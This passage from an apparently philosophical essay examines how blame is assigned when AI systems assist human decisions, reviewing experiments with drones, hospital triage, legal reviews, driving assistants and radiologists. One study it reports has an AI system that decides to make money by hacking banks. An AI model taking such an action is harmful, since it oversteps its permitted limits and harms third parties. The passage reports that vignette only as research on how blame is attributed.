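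The readings can also differ about people who were equally careless. Suppose two officers, Anna and Beth, work at different posts, and both have orders to zoom in on every vehicle before approving a strike. One evening neither zooms in, and each approves a strike on a family carrying poles on the roof of their car. Zooming in would have revealed the mistake. Anna's software nearly always recognises such loads, but a brief sensor fault spoiled this image. Beth's software never recognises them at dusk. Neither officer has any reason to suspect a problem.

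On the input reading, Anna and Beth reasoned equally carelessly and deserve equal blame. On the joint reading, Anna's mechanism could recognise a harmless load in many similar situations, while Beth's could not, so Beth can plead a lack of control that Anna can't. It is hard to believe that Beth deserves less blame because her software was worse in a way she knew nothing about. A defender of the joint reading can avoid this result by tracing Beth's blame to her failure to zoom in, but then that failure explains all of her blame, and we end up assessing her just as we would on the input reading. The choice of boundary affects how much blame Beth receives in this case, and the case counts against using the joint reading to assess an individual operator.

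The boundary also matters when everyone took care. Suppose the designers tested the software thoroughly, the ministry passed on everything it knew, and the commander allowed ten minutes, all of which the officer used. But the feed was too dark to show the poles, and an unforeseeable fault produced the label "hostile". No one failed in a duty, so no one deserves blame or punishment. On the input reading, the officer still had control of her approval and can tell the family's relatives why she gave it. On the joint reading, the mechanism may have been unable to respond to the reason against the strike, and if so, nobody had guidance control of the decision. Relatives who asked whether anyone was responsible would therefore get a different answer on each reading.

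## How people assign blame for AI-assisted decisions

The relatives of the family in the car would probably blame somebody long before an inquiry worked out where the officer's deciding mechanism ended. Researchers usually study how people assign blame in such cases by describing an accident to volunteers and asking who was responsible. In a few experiments, the volunteers operate a system themselves and then rate their own part in what went wrong. Unlike observers, operators have a motive to excuse themselves, but they also know more about how they decided.

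### Operators judging themselves

*Don't blame me* tested its dilemma about overseers on 274 people, who supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. When the drone got into difficulty, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those offered. A simulated AI system greyed out any of the six actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. The correct action was available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to judge. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

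Participants with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The single-action group also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. It is unclear whether they thought the AI system was more responsible instead, because the abstract reports no change in how participants rated the system, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

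People given only one action could still reject it, much as the watch officer could refuse a strike. They did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, probably because rejecting it would not have got the drone out of trouble. The officer had more of a choice than they did, because her refusal would have saved the family.

Nobody could have prevented the last crash by choosing a different action. Participants who had six actions to choose from still felt responsible, presumably because they didn't know this. Their feelings seem to have depended on the alternatives they thought they had, whereas Fischer bases responsibility on how the action actually came about.

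Self-interest may also affect these ratings. According to *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for wrong ones. This resembles the moral buffering that Dobos and colleagues describe. Self-interest can't fully explain the drone results, since every group had a crash to excuse, but having only one option gives people a better excuse.

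### Observers judging an operator

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two experiments with 780 people in total. In both, a hospital's AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

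In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, in which the system needed the nurse's authorisation, acted unless she intervened, or ran without human oversight. People held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions. Their ratings of her changed greatly only in the third, where they presumably blamed her less. These participants seem to have given little weight to the difference between approving a recommendation and failing to veto one, which matters to many writers on human control.

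The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. This significantly affected the ratings of the IT staff and the board, though it explained only about 2% and 3% of the variation in them. It had no significant effect on the ratings of the nurse or the system. According to the abstract, design failures shift blame to people higher up without making the operator seem less important.

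In a vignette study of a legal decision, people blamed the human less as the AI did more. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults aged 18 to 35 read about a recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions and rated the human reviewer and the AI on seven-point scales. They also rated how far the decision was the reviewer's own and how much control the reviewer had.

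| The AI's role | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Reviewer's ownership | Reviewer's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.66 | 5.07 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 | 4.70 | 3.94 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked procedure | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

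The reviewer's responsibility fell most from the first version to the second, in which the AI began to recommend a decision. Under the function test, the AI would also change from an input to part of the mechanism at this point. But the versions also differed in the reviewer's authority and opportunities to intervene, so Liu and Li can't tell which change mattered.

"Ownership" and "control" also mean something different here than in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. To measure ownership, Liu and Li asked whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement, whereas Fischer requires an agent to have taken responsibility for a mechanism. To measure control, they asked whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI's work, which is closer to regulative control than to guidance control. The vignettes had already described these powers, so participants may have been repeating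 what they had read. Liu and Li acknowledge this, and add that their responsibility score combines legal responsibility, blame and the duty to prevent errors.

The nurse experiments don't necessarily conflict with Liu and Li's. The first nurse experiment changed when the nurse could intervene. Liu and Li also changed how much of the thinking the reviewer did, which may matter more to observers.

People assigning blame may care about who chooses the harmful act. In part of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a person and an AI system work together, with one giving an instruction to make money and the other deciding to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking.

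### AI advisers, human advisers and plain tools

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, examined whether people treat an AI adviser differently from an ordinary device. In their main study, 746 people read about a driver at a junction with poor visibility as another car approached. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could alert the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or did not. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

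After a crash, an active assistant lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47, but the driver still scored 68 points higher than the assistant. When there was no crash, participants gave the two about equal credit. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants mostly described it as a tool.

A follow-up study with 194 people replaced the AI assistant with a device without AI and considered only the crash. Switching this device on made no significant difference to the rating of either the driver or the device. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with a plain tool. The device ratings support this conclusion better than the driver ratings do. The plain device's rating fell by 14 points when it was active, while the AI's had risen by 47. The driver's rating fell by 17 points with the plain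 device and 28 with the AI. Those two figures are not very different, and they come from separate studies.

A human adviser is a better comparison for a system that recommends an action. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher scores gave the adviser more. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and people punished the decision-maker no less for following a human than for following an AI. They seem to have treated the AI much like a human adviser.

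### Mock jurors and doctors

A patient who sues a radiologist may be able to show that AI software found what the doctor missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

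The harsher judgement may be fair, because a warning from the AI gives a radiologist a reason to look again. But participants, unlike the radiologist, knew that the warning was correct. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced support for the patient from a half to a third.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment by the same research group, which varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist had seen no bleeding, and that the patient had suffered brain damage. In one version, he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he also read it beforehand. In the first version, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought he had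 failed in his duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second.

Participants may have credited him for forming his own view before he saw the AI's, or just for looking twice. An experiment in which he read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would help separate these explanations.

In both studies of radiologists, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the doctor. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, instead used a case in which the patient was harmed whatever the AI advised. They repeated the design of a 2020 American study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and added German participants because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the case, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug or a non-standard one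 for a cancer patient, and the doctor then gives one of the two. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | 1,202 American laypeople | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
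| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

When the AI agreed with the doctor, the Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. The AI's agreement made a significant difference to the German physicians' ratings only when the dose was non-standard, and to the German laypeople's ratings only when it was standard.

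An operator can gain some protection from blame by following an AI system, even when the result is bad. Participants may have taken the AI's agreement as evidence that the dose was defensible, as they might have taken a colleague's second opinion. If so, they were treating the recommendation as an input to human deliberation.

### Blame that software cannot bear

Many participants in these experiments held the software itself responsible. A court can't do that, so someone else has to bear the software's share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as the loss of a business's data. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. Whether they blamed the AI had little to do with whether they thought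 the AI systems they used could plan or feel.

The researchers then told participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant then raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

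In 71 of the 97 cases in which participants had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the user or the victim. Much of this could be rescaling, because the remaining parties' percentages have to grow when one party drops out. Nguyen and colleagues could allow for rescaling in 95 cases, and in 26 of them the user or the victim received more blame than rescaling would explain. The AIs in these cases were not decision aids, but the result suggests how an operator could end up with part of the blame that people would otherwise give to her software.

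### The two readings compared with the results

On the joint reading, we might expect blame to move away from the operator as the aid does more of the selecting, while on the input reading we might expect it to stay with whoever approves. Liu and Li's results fit the first expectation, but the nurse's ratings and the experiment on selfish advice fit the second better. The drone operators felt less responsible only when the AI had done all of the selecting.

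But these expectations are only loosely connected to the two readings, since misleading software can excuse the reviewer on the input reading too. Neither reading makes the software itself responsible, so neither explains why participants rated an AI's responsibility at 4.76 out of 7. Some participants may have meant only that the AI caused the outcome, as we might say that a burst pipe was responsible for a flood.

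A more informative experiment would keep the operator's conduct the same and vary the quality of her software without her knowledge, as in the case of Anna and Beth. The second nurse experiment comes close to this. Its participants judged the nurse almost identically whether or not her system met the tracking and tracing conditions, which suggests that they would not excuse Beth for having worse software. On this point, they agree with the argument against using the joint reading to assess an individual operator.

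### Effects on practice

Even mistaken judgements about blame can change what operators do. Suppose an AI system flags possible bleeds on 100 stroke patients' scans, but only 20 of the patients have one. A radiologist who examines all the scans finds 18 of the 20 bleeds and correctly clears the other 80 patients. The two patients whose bleeds he missed may sue, and the AI's correct warning will count against him. A jury hearing either lawsuit would not see the 80 patients he correctly cleared. If he had deferred to every warning, he would have missed no bleeds, but those 80 patients might have gone without a drug that could have helped them.

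Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing at all. A radiologist might therefore follow a warning he believes is false. His record could look just like that of someone with automation bias, even though he had assessed the scan himself and disagreed with the AI.

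Hospitals also have a reason to make radiologists record a reading before they see the AI's result. This could improve their decisions, as judging first did for the trainee teachers in Yan's experiment. But a careless first reading might look as good in court as a careful one.

The drone operators felt as responsible with two available actions as with six, so designers could also be tempted to keep operators feeling responsible by giving them a useless second option. *Don't blame me* warns against such "pseudo-choices".

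The size of these effects in real disputes is uncertain because the mock jurors answered individually, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case, and most malpractice claims settle out of court.

### From assigned blame to deserved blame

Surveys can't establish whether an operator deserves blame, because observers can be wrong about what she controlled, knew and ought to have done. The outcome can also influence their judgment. Longin and colleagues' participants, for example, gave the active assistant 86 more points for an avoided crash than for an actual one. Operators can misjudge their own blame too. An officer who approves every strike without looking may feel no guilt because the software recommended it, and a careful officer may feel terrible about a death she could not have foreseen.

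Fischer and Ravizza explain responsibility through attitudes such as resentment, but their theory is about who is a suitable candidate for resentment. A survey of people's attitudes is therefore not necessarily good evidence about who is responsible. If most people resented the nurse for a death that happened while she was off duty, she still would not be a suitable candidate.

Surveys could have some bearing on where the mechanism ends, because Fischer and Ravizza distinguish mechanisms by what seems natural to them. If nearly everyone found it natural to say that the reviewer and the AI had decided together, that would somewhat support the joint reading. These experiments mostly asked about blame and responsibility instead. Liu and Li's ownership questions came closest to asking who had decided. Participants saw the decision as less the reviewer's own when the AI did more, but they had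 already read in the vignettes how little of the work the reviewer had done.
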